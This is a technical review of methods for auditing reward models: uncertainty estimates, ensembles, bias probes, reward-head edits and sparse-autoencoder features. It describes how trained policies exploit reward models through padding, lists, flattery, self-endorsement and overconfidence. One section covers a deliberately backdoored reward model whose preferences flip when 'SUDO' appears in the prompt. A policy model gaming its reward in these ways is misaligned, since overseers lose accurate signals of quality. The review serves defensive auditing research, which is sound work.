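Negative log-likelihood is the Bradley-Terry loss on the test pairs, so lower is better, and it penalises confident mistakes. PURM delayed the decline and raised the peak, but the mean of five would have ranked first on accuracy and log-likelihood.

High uncertainty from PURM could also mean either that the annotators were inconsistent or that the text is unfamiliar, and an auditor needs to separate the two. The uncertainty rose as Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training labels, peaked when half were reversed, and then fell as the labels became consistent in the opposite direction. It was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat.

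### Calibration

*RewardUQ* compares the Bayesian linear head with three other methods: 20 small heads on one frozen backbone, eight low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify the backbone), and dropout, which randomly switches off some coordinates of the hidden state. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. They used backbones of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters for the two methods that need the least compute and up to 4 billion for the others.

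The comparison uses calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If annotators agree with 70% of the predictions that a reward model makes with 80% confidence, the error for that group is 0.10. All four methods typically had errors below 0.10. A similar measure for the ends of the error bars was typically below 0.04, though it can be low just because the bars are wide.

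The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings on a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones, but it fell behind the 20 heads on one dataset. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the backbone frozen did much better when it came from a model already trained to predict preferences, which is the kind of model an auditor has. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, apparently because the larger models were overconfident.

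The comparison did not include any reinforcement learning, and a reward model that is well calibrated on a fixed test set can still make large errors on the responses that a policy finds. Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. If the wrong 10% all share a format that the policy can produce at will, then by the end of training the reward model will be wrong much more than 10% of the time when it is 90% confident.

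### Combining several reward models

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from disagreement. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of its members:

- mean: r̄ = (1/k)Σrᵢ
- worst case: the lowest rᵢ
- variance-penalised: r̄ − λ(1/k)Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With five members and λ = 0.5, the rules treat three made-up responses as follows:

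| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Exploit of one member | 8, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Exploit of all members | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mean scores the exploit that works on only one member above the good answer, but the other two rules do not. All three rules score the exploit that works on every member above the good answer.

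Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models and combined their scores in ensembles. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles achieved about 30% more gold reward than the average single model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the models' scores still led to over-optimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance between the scores did not. Ensembles of four models worked nearly as well as ensembles of five.

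In PPO, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a drift penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably reduced the gain in gold reward. With clean labels, disagreement among the ensemble members nearly tripled while the policy trained on their mean score. This is consistent with the policy exploiting individual members, but the disagreement was again measured during training rather than before it.

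Before comparing ensemble members, an auditor should subtract each member's average score for the prompt. Otherwise, the arbitrary offsets that the Bradley-Terry loss allows would look like disagreement.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every pretrained model into five reward models, each with a different fine-tuning seed.

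The 25 reward models for a task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretrained bases each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. When other reward models rescored the winners, those that shared the selecting model's base rated them more highly than those with a different base, even at the largest size. Agreement among reward models that share a base is therefore weak evidence that a score is right.

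Best-of-n results on summaries were consistent with this. According to a larger gold reward model, responses chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat those from the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five with the same base and the mean rule reached 87.3%, and one with five different bases reached 90%. Varying only the fine-tuning seed thus gave less than half the improvement that using different bases did.

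Even different bases did not remove all exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues found several that every member rewarded:

- In dialogue, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the original, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
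- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members extrapolate the same way.

The gold measure can also share these errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their gold reward model on the same preference data as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking in the same policies.

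### Several heads or several models

Measuring disagreement among heads takes far less memory and compute than measuring disagreement among models. If h has 4,096 coordinates, five linear heads need about 20,000 parameters in total and one pass through the backbone, while five separate 8-billion-parameter models need 40 billion parameters and five passes. Low-rank adapters take less memory than separate models but still need one pass each. Computing the width from Zhang and colleagues requires one pass over the training data and a stored matrix of about 17 million numbers. Most auditors cannot pretrain several models from scratch, but they could fine-tune reward models on public base models from different developers.

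Compute per response matters less in an audit than in reinforcement learning, because the auditor scores a fixed set of responses only once. What the lower-compute methods miss is therefore more important than the compute they save. If the backbone maps a good and a bad response to the same h, every head gives both the same score, and the confidence width for the difference between them is zero. A reward model with another backbone might still distinguish them.

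### Whether uncertainty marks exploits

Penalising uncertainty can discourage real improvement, since an unfamiliar response may still be good. A correct proof in unusual notation may get an uncertain score because the preference data contain nothing like it, but its true reward is as likely to be above that score as below. When Sun and colleagues raised PURM's penalty to five times its best value, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

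A more serious objection is that a reward model can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a hundred times as much data cuts the width to about a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. The ideal head w* in the derivation has the same bias, because it represents the reward that produced the annotators' choices.

Experiments with a gold reward model can hide this problem. Coste and colleagues' tests and Zhang and colleagues' comparison of width with the proxy–gold gap both used a gold model to label the training data and to judge the results, so any bias in its preferences counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and an outside judge, and reached more negative conclusions about ensembles.

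Defenders of uncertainty estimates can argue that a bias in the data often does little harm until the policy's responses move beyond the range of the data, where they are unfamiliar to the reward model. The summaries fit this argument because they grew much longer than those in the preference data. A measure that increases with distance from that data might have flagged them even though the ensemble members agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend looking for such measures, and the width in Zhang and colleagues' experiments rose during over-optimisation.

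The lists do not fit it. If 8% of the answers in the training data were lists, the reward models were trained on roughly 3,500 of them, so a single list was an ordinary response. Only the frequency of lists in the policy's output was unusual, and an error bar on an individual response cannot show that.

Nobody seems to have ranked reward models by their uncertainty before reinforcement learning and checked the ranking against later over-optimisation. An auditor could take best-of-n winners, as in the proposed outlier test, and rescore them with reward models built on other pretrained bases. Searching for responses on which the models disagree, as in the Adv-RM method, could add cases that sampling misses. The auditor would then compare winners with similar proxy rewards and check whether those the models disagree on have lower gold reward, as judged by people or by a model not trained on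 the same preference data. If the reward models overrate the winners they agree on just as often, the errors come from shared biases, and adding more models trained on the same data is unlikely to expose them.

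## Testing for known biases with probes and the reward head

Reward models share many known biases, such as preferences for long answers, flattery and answers without caveats. An auditor can test for each one with pairs of responses that differ only in the suspected feature.

### From matched pairs to a direction

The procedure for one bias has four steps:

1. Write two versions of a response to each of many prompts, one with the feature and one without. For missing caveats, take good answers and delete phrases such as "in most cases".
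2. Run both versions through the reward model and store their final hidden states.
3. Average the differences to get the bias direction, v = mean of (h_with − h_without).
4. Compute w·v.

In the earlier example, padding changed h from (1, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 6), so v = (0, 0, 4). With w = (1, 0.5, 0.5), w·v is 2, which is how much the padding raised the score.

The two numbers match because r = w·h + b, so w·v always equals the average score gap between the two versions, provided that h is the vector that enters the reward head, after any final normalisation. An auditor could get the same number by subtracting scores, without access to the hidden states. Access to the hidden states also gives the auditor the direction v, which they can compare with the directions for other biases or remove from the reward head.

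The result depends on how well the pairs isolate the feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for a bias against hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise identical answers. To test for a length bias, they had a language model expand correct mathematics solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. Expanding a solution this way can also change its clarity or tone. One precaution is to have the same model rewrite both versions, so that these side effects largely cancel.

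Length bias differed among the five reward models tested. An older one favoured verbose answers, while several newer ones penalised verbosity so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. All five scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. When the correct answer contained a hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a bias. If padding raises the reward by 2 points on essay prompts and lowers it by 2 on mathematics prompts, w·v is zero over an even mixture, but a policy can learn to pad only its essays. The auditor should compute w·v separately for each kind of prompt.

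### Features that are easy to decode but earn no reward

A common alternative is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from h whether a response has the feature. High accuracy shows that h contains information about the feature, but the reward head may ignore that information. Suppose h has two coordinates and w = (4, 0):

| Feature | v | Standard deviation along v | Probe accuracy | w·v |
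|---|---|---|---|---|
| British spelling | (0, 5) | 0.5 | Almost 100% | 0 |
| Flattery | (0.3, 0) | 1 | 56% | 1.2 |

An auditor who ranked British spelling and flattery by probe accuracy would investigate spelling, though only flattery affects the score. British spelling shifts the hidden state h by ten standard deviations, so a probe almost always detects it, but its direction v is orthogonal to the reward head's weights w. Flattery shifts h by less than a third of a standard deviation, so a probe barely beats guessing. It still adds 1.2 points to the score, which gives the flattering version a 77% chance of being preferred. With a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by e¹², or about 163,000.

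### Probe accuracy and trained policies

Probe accuracy may still be informative about a reward model's general quality. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they froze the reward model and trained a linear classifier on h to predict human ratings, grouped into two classes in the easy version and three in the hard one.

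They also trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They used each reward model to train a policy with PPO and measured how often the trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's. The correlation between accuracy on the hard version and this win rate was above 0.8 for each of the six tasks.

This is rare evidence that measuring h before reinforcement learning can predict the outcome. But the reward models differed mainly in base model size and amount of data, either of which could improve both the probes and the policies. Ordinary accuracy on preference pairs might have predicted the outcome just as well. Another limitation is that the win rate measures a reward model's usefulness, not its exploitability.

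Some probe scores are also hard to interpret. On the easy complexity task, five reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters all scored exactly 90.9%, which suggests that their classifiers predicted only the more common label.

Wang, Huo and colleagues also grouped the hidden states of rated responses into clusters. During PPO, they skipped updates on responses whose hidden states were far from every cluster centre. The policy trained this way won 62.5% of comparisons. Standard PPO won 57.4%, and PPO with the same number of responses dropped at random won 54.3%. Like the outlier methods, this method acts on responses from a policy already in training.

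### A wider set of matched pairs

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 matched pairs in 13 subcategories. For the eight subcategories on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented court case. The flawed versions were 1% longer on average, so length explains little of the result. The other five subcategories come from an existing benchmark and include polished answers to the wrong question.

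On the 967 test pairs, eight reward models preferred the good answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time. These are the percentages overall and for three of the legal subcategories:

| Reward model | All pairs | Invented sources | Missing part of a legal test | Missing caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 0.6B | 67.5 | 33.9 | 58.6 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0 | 93.6 | 45.7 | 74.3 |
| GRM, 3B | 74.2 | 43.6 | 67.1 | 21.4 |
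| Skywork V2, 3B | 82.8 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 75.7 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0 | 90.3 | 58.6 | 57.1 |
| FsfairX, 8B | 71.8 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 40.0 |
| Skywork, 8B | 84.1 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 62.9 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9 | 98.4 | 61.4 | 77.1 |

InternLM2 1.8B and GRM 3B have similar overall scores but different weaknesses. In 79% of pairs, GRM scores the version without caveats at least as high as the version with them, so a policy trained against GRM might well learn to drop caveats. The experiments did not include a policy that could confirm this.

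### Editing the reward head

HARVE uses bias directions to repair a reward model without retraining it. For each reward model, the researchers took the three or four legal subcategories on which it did worst. In each, they kept only the "fooled" pairs, in which the reward model scored the flawed answer higher. They averaged h_flawed − h_good over these pairs and scaled the result to length 1. With P for the projection onto the space spanned by these directions, the new reward head is

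w_new = w − αPw

where α sets the strength of the edit. For a single direction v of length 1, this is w − α(w·v)v. In the padding example, w = (1, 0.5, 0.5) and v = (0, 0, 1). With α = 1 the new head is (1, 0.5, 0), which ignores length. With α = 2.5 it is (1, 0.5, −0.75), which penalises length more strongly than the original rewarded it.

The researchers chose α separately for each reward model, and all eight values were between 1.1 and 2.5, so every edited head reverses its original response to the targeted directions. The reversal helps on test pairs where the flaw is always bad, but a policy trained with an edited head might learn the opposite fault, such as adding needless caveats.

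Averaging only the fooled pairs also makes w·v positive by construction, because the flawed answer scores higher in every one of them. The average cosine between v and w was −0.05 with all the training pairs and +0.24 with only the fooled ones. The researchers conclude that the fooled pairs better isolate what the reward model rewards. But the cosine would have risen even if the mistakes were random, and each direction averages only 3 to 20 pairs.

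On held-out pairs, which provide better evidence, the paper reports an average gain of 21.1 percentage points on the targeted subcategories, although its listed results for the eight models average about 24. Fine-tuning on the same flawed pairs, mixed with general preference data, produced a much smaller gain. On the other subcategories, five models improved and three got worse, by up to 1.9 points.

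To see what the directions contain, the researchers split each one into a part shared with a general style direction and a remainder. Removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy on the targeted subcategories by 0.8 points, removing the remainder alone raised it by 5.3, and removing the full direction raised it by 16.7. They take this as a sign that the features interact. A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when the score gap within a pair changes sign, so two partial corrections can each flip few pairs but together flip many.

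Fein and colleagues remove the direction from the hidden state instead, but for a linear reward head this is the same edit:

w·(h − α(v·h)v) = (w − α(w·v)v)·h

Most experiments used α = 1, which removes a direction without reversing it. The edit reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did little to reduce sycophancy or a preference for particular models' writing styles. For such biases, a single v is probably a poor summary of what the reward model rewards.

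Liu, Bo and colleagues tested their edited models only on fixed pairs, without reinforcement learning or best-of-n. The gain therefore shows that the edit corrects rankings of known flaws, but not that a policy would exploit the edited model less.

### Tracing a score through the layers

The software library *reward-lens* projects the hidden state after every layer, not just the last, onto w and finds the depth at which the score gap between two responses reaches half its final value. On about 695 RewardBench pairs, this depth was about 90% of the way through the network for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. For ArmoRM, which has several reward heads, it was 64% to 78% on average and varied much more between pairs.

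A transformer's final hidden state is the sum of its components' outputs, so attribution can split the score into one contribution per component. The largest contributions came overwhelmingly from the last layers, and the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

Activation patching tests a component's causal effect directly by replacing its output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response, rerunning the rest of the network and measuring the change in score. Attribution and patching ranked the components differently, which suggests that attribution did not identify the ones that matter. The mean rank correlation across 64 components was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork pair, attribution gave the last feed-forward block the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but patching the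 first feed-forward block had the largest effect, 30.3 points.

These correlations come from one pair for each of three kinds of preference, so their exact values mean little. Patching an early component also disturbs everything after it. The 30.3-point effect is almost five times the average score gap for pairs of that kind, which suggests the patch produced activations unlike those of any real response. Even so, an auditor who wants to know which component causes a bias should not rely on attribution.

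*reward-lens* also measures the cosine between w and directions for six concepts. For the Skywork model, the cosines ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Confidence had a cosine of 0.261, so the head appears to reward both confidence and hedging, even though they are opposites. This may be because the example pairs share another difference, such as better writing in the versions that show the concept.

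In the library's bias tests, the same model penalised length, confidence and sycophancy, although the directions for verbosity, confidence and agreement all had positive cosines with w. The paper suggests that the model rewards agreement on substance but penalises flattery. That may be right, but each bias test used only one to three pairs, which is far too few to tell.

Finally, the researcher added increasing multiples of each concept direction to the hidden state and measured the score. For the Skywork model, the results were straight lines, which the paper calls a strong signal that the concept has a linear representation. But the default is to add the direction at the final layer, where

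w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Adding any vector at this point, even a random one, would give a straight line, apart from small effects of the final normalisation. For all six concepts, the slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine, as the formula predicts for directions of equal length. A straight line would be more informative if the direction were added at an earlier layer, because the layers in between are not linear.

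### Reward heads with labels

Some reward models come with named directions, so an auditor might hope to skip the matched pairs. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* presents ArmoRM as a model whose heads each correspond to an interpretable objective, such as honesty or safety. A separate network weights the heads based on the prompt.

The model card by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, lists the 19 heads and gives an example prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful". The head with the largest weight is "code-complexity", at 0.20, and verbosity is second in magnitude, at −0.11. The prompt has nothing to do with code, so the "code-complexity" label evidently does not describe what that head contributes to the score. ArmoRM also has no single w, because the weights change with the prompt. *reward-lens*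 uses the average of the 19 weight vectors instead, so its ArmoRM results are approximate.

One researcher tested whether each of 19 heads gives higher scores to the responses that people prefer, and counted at least 65% agreement as a pass. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, only one head passed. On RewardBench, where many pairs isolate one quality, 17 passed. The researcher then built pairs whose human ratings differed clearly in one quality and little in the others. The verbosity head ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly, but the helpfulness head ranked only 67% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, and four heads with other labels did better on those pairs.

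Part of this check is unreliable because four of the labels it uses, including "engagement" and "harmlessness", do not appear on the model card. The results for verbosity and helpfulness are more credible, since those heads exist and the test used ratings of the same kind. They suggest a label can be accurate for a simple property of the text but much less accurate for a broad one. An auditor should test a head with matched pairs before trusting its label.

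### Choosing which biases to correct

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, address a practical problem, which is that a reward model may have several biases and only some of them matter for the planned prompts. Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder with one coordinate, z, reserved for each of a list of biases, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It then computes the direction

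C = Cov(h, z)

from ordinary responses. Because the score is linear in h, w·C is the covariance between the score and the bias. If z is simply 1 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise, C points in the same direction as the difference between the two group means. The method is therefore close to the matched-pair procedure, except that ordinary responses are not matched. If longer answers also tend to be more detailed, C for length will include detail, and removing it may cost accuracy. The researchers limit this by choosing an edit strength that keeps the loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a fixed budget.

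They also tried editing along the direction that the autoencoder uses to represent each bias. This raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for C. Evidently, a direction can represent a feature well but poorly indicate how the score depends on that feature.

The method ranks the biases for a new set of prompts by how strongly they covary with the score and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs responses but no preference labels, so an auditor could run it on the starting policy's responses before training. It chose the same biases with 100 examples per subset as with the full set in 89% of trials. On one benchmark, its choices included the most useful edit in 86% of cases.

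Combining several edits raised average accuracy across five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on the three benchmarks. The largest gain was on pairs where people had preferred the response with the less attractive style. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still no better than chance.

Unlike the HARVE researchers, Liu, Miao and colleagues tested an edited reward model on policies. They trained two policies with GRPO, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model before and after editing, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers:

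| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
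| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

The original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic, and the edit largely prevented this without lowering quality. Best-of-n with up to 256 responses gave similar results. This is good evidence that biases in the reward head pass to the policy, but it comes from a single reward model, which gained more from editing than the others on two of the three benchmarks. The edits also changed several biases together, so the experiment does not show whether the bias with the largest w·v would have grown most during training, which is what an auditor would want to forecast.

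### When removing one bias strengthens another

A corrected reward model needs a new audit, because the policy may learn a different exploit. Suppose a starting policy produces plain, padded and overconfident answers equally often, and that padding adds 1.5 points to the reward and overconfidence adds 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives 71% padded answers and 26% overconfident ones. If an edit removes only the reward for padding, the share of overconfident answers rises to 79%, even though w·v for overconfidence is unchanged.

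In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed such a shift in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have shown the harm.

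They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of audit texts can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the policy to another bias or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every text in the set, because the policy will produce a different mix of responses from the one in the set. They advise testing a correction on at least two starting policies, using best-of-n or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked without either side effect. The GRPO results for the edited Mistral model cover length and sycophancy, but a shift towards overconfidence could have gone unnoticed.

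## Searching for biases nobody has listed

Matched pairs can only test for a bias the auditor already knows to look for, but a policy may learn to exploit one that nobody has listed. To search more widely, an auditor can split the hidden states into many simple features and check which of them raise the score.

### Splitting a score into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

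h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each d_i is a fixed direction, f_i is the activity of feature i in a given response, and c is a constant vector. The dictionary usually has several times as many features as h has coordinates, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one text. Researchers hope that each feature then matches one recognisable property, such as an apology or a numbered list.

Because the score is linear in h, it splits in the same way, as *reward-lens* points out:

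r ≈ Σ f_i(w·d_i) + constant

One unit of feature i adds w·d_i to the score. This number depends only on stored weights, so the auditor can rank every feature without running the reward model again.

Suppose a dictionary has three features that occur independently:

| Feature | w·d_i | f_i when active | Points added when active | Share of responses | Average points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
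| Step-by-step working | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Friendly opening | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Self-endorsement ("this answer is accurate") | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

Self-endorsement has by far the largest weight, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in scores on ordinary responses. Even if the reward model misranked every pair containing self-endorsement, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points.

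A policy can make self-endorsement common. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of self-endorsement by e⁶, or about 400, which raises its share from 0.1% to 29%. With β = 0.25, the share reaches 99%. An auditor who ranked features by their average contribution to ordinary scores would rank self-endorsement last.

The auditor has to read the responses in which each top feature is most active and decide whether the property deserves a reward, since some top features may track correctness. It also helps to multiply w·d_i by the feature's typical activity, because a feature with a small weight can still affect the reward substantially if it takes large values.

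*reward-lens* includes code for this ranking, but its author had not yet run the decomposition on a reward model when he released the library in April 2026. He estimates that training an autoencoder for one layer takes 8 to 24 hours on a single A100 GPU.

The autoencoder also fails to reproduce part of h. If e is that part, the feature list misses w·e points of the score. Suppose |w| = 1, h has length 100 and e has length 10. The error is 1% of the squared length of h, but it could account for up to 10 points. The auditor can compute w·e for every response and should examine high-scoring responses where w·e is large, because no feature on the list explains those points.

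### Features that respond to small changes in wording

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study why small changes to a text can reverse a reward model's preference. The researchers tested two Skywork V2 models, the safety-trained Beaver 7B, and a 7-billion-parameter model with a deliberate backdoor: the word "SUDO" in the prompt reverses its preferences. They took pairs that each model ranked correctly and altered them in three ways:

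- GPT-4o paraphrased the words to which the score was most sensitive.
- A fixed phrase at the end of the good answer warned that it might be harmful, and another at the end of the bad answer praised it as helpful and safe.
- For the poisoned model only, the trigger word appeared in the prompt.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing reversed 31% to 53% of the correct preferences, the added phrases 27% to 76%, and the trigger word 92.5%.

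The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on activations from layer 12. Many more layers process the text after that point, so w·d_i does not give a feature's effect on the score there. They instead selected the 200 features whose average activity rose most when they altered the text. Many features that were rarely active on ordinary responses became strongly active on altered ones, much like self-endorsement in the example. The researchers then switched the selected features off and rescored the pairs:

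| Reward model | Alteration | Reversals corrected | Unaltered pairs still right | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Added phrases | 25.2% | 83.9% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | Added phrases | 60.5% | 74.8% | 83.0% | 57.9% |
| Beaver 7B | Added phrases | 39.3% | 91.4% | 27.8% | 27.9% |
| Poisoned 7B | Added phrases | 50.4% | 82.5% | 41.8% | 41.6% |
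| Poisoned 7B | Trigger word | 95.1% | 95.6% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

Suppression nearly removed the backdoor at little cost. For the added phrases it corrected far fewer reversals, and it badly damaged the Qwen model.

In a control on the poisoned model, switching off 200 random features corrected only 14.1% of the reversals caused by trigger words and 27.0% of those caused by added phrases, so the choice of features mattered for both. For paraphrases, random features corrected about as many reversals as the selected ones (34.8% and 35.4%). The paraphrasing stopped as soon as a preference reversed, so the two responses' scores were probably close, and almost any disturbance would have flipped some preferences back.

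A small classifier on the autoencoder's features could also tell altered pairs from unaltered ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the harmlessness data. The same classifier on raw activations reached 0.54 to 0.88. The features contain no information that the raw activations lack, but the researchers averaged both over all the tokens in a response. Averaging can blur one unusual word in the raw activations but leaves a rare feature visible, which may explain the gap. Part of the classifier's success came from recognising GPT-4o's style. When Claude wrote the paraphrases for the Skywork Llama model, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.896.

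### Features behind a preference for formatting

For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reused public autoencoders made for base models instead of training their own. They tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and one on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, bold text and lists, and plain copies with the same words. The researchers scored each feature by how much its activity rose under Markdown, divided by how much that rise varied between answers. They then set the ten highest-scoring features to zero.

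These are the average accuracies of the six Llama models on RM-Bench:

| Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: the correct response has the richer style | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal: both have the same style | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard: the wrong response has the richer style | 46.2% | 53.5% |

Accuracy on easy pairs should fall when style stops helping. The small change on normal pairs suggests that the models still judged content about as well as before. Results for the Gemma model were similar, and its accuracy on hard pairs rose from 39.1% to 44.8%.

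Reward models with the same base seem to detect formatting through the same features but reward it differently. When the researchers took the ten features they had found on a Skywork model and suppressed them in a Tulu model, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs. An auditor can therefore reuse a dictionary across related models but has to measure each feature's effect on the score in each model.

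Sun, Yu and colleagues' claim that sparse decomposition is a prerequisite for removing the bias seems too strong. They base it on a simpler edit, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, which lowered overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But that edit subtracts the same vector from every response, even those without formatting. Fein and colleagues had already reduced length bias without an autoencoder by removing only each response's component along the bias direction.

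The public autoencoders reproduced the reward model's activations well only in the first ten layers, after which the error grew by orders of magnitude. Even in those ten layers, replacing the activations with their reconstructions moved a Skywork model's score by 0.65 to 1.14 points, depending on the layer. To rank features by w·d_i, an auditor would need an autoencoder trained on the reward model's own final hidden states.

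Another problem is working out what a feature represents. In public dictionaries, a language model has labelled each feature after reading the texts that activate it most. GPT-4o-mini labelled one of the formatting features "terms related to software installation and usage instructions", but the texts show that the feature responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, which are common in software manuals. An auditor who read only the label would have missed a formatting bias.

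Liu, Miao and colleagues likewise note that a sparse decomposition does not determine which coordinate represents which property. In BIASREDUCER they used controlled rewrites to match coordinates to properties, for instance by lengthening and shortening the same response. An auditor who starts from an unfamiliar feature can instead guess which property it represents and test the guess with matched pairs.

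Two other designs, SARM and SparseRM, build new reward models on sparse features. If the score depends only on these features, their contributions add up to the score exactly, and none of it comes from reconstruction error. But both designs require retraining or a different architecture, as Sun, Yu and colleagues point out, so they are more useful to developers than to an auditor with a finished reward model.

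### Tracing a bias to training pairs

Once an auditor has found a bias, the developers will want to know which preference pairs caused it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimated this with a quantity called susceptibility, which uses the reward model's weights and training data instead of its activations. The calculation has three steps:

1. Starting from the trained weights, sample many nearby sets of weights that still fit the preference data well.
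2. For each sample, record the loss φ on a benchmark of interest and the loss ℓ_j on training pair j, minus the average loss over all pairs.
3. Compute the susceptibility χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j).

Suppose four sampled versions of the model give ℓ_j = −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, with φ = 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The covariance is −0.035, so χ_j is 0.035. The versions that fit this pair better do worse on the benchmark, so giving the pair more weight in training should raise the benchmark loss.

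Wang, Donoway and Murfet computed susceptibilities for 74,508 preference pairs and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model. They solved for pair weights that should raise the loss on RM-Bench's easy pairs and lower it on the hard ones. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights. After retraining, accuracy on hard pairs rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

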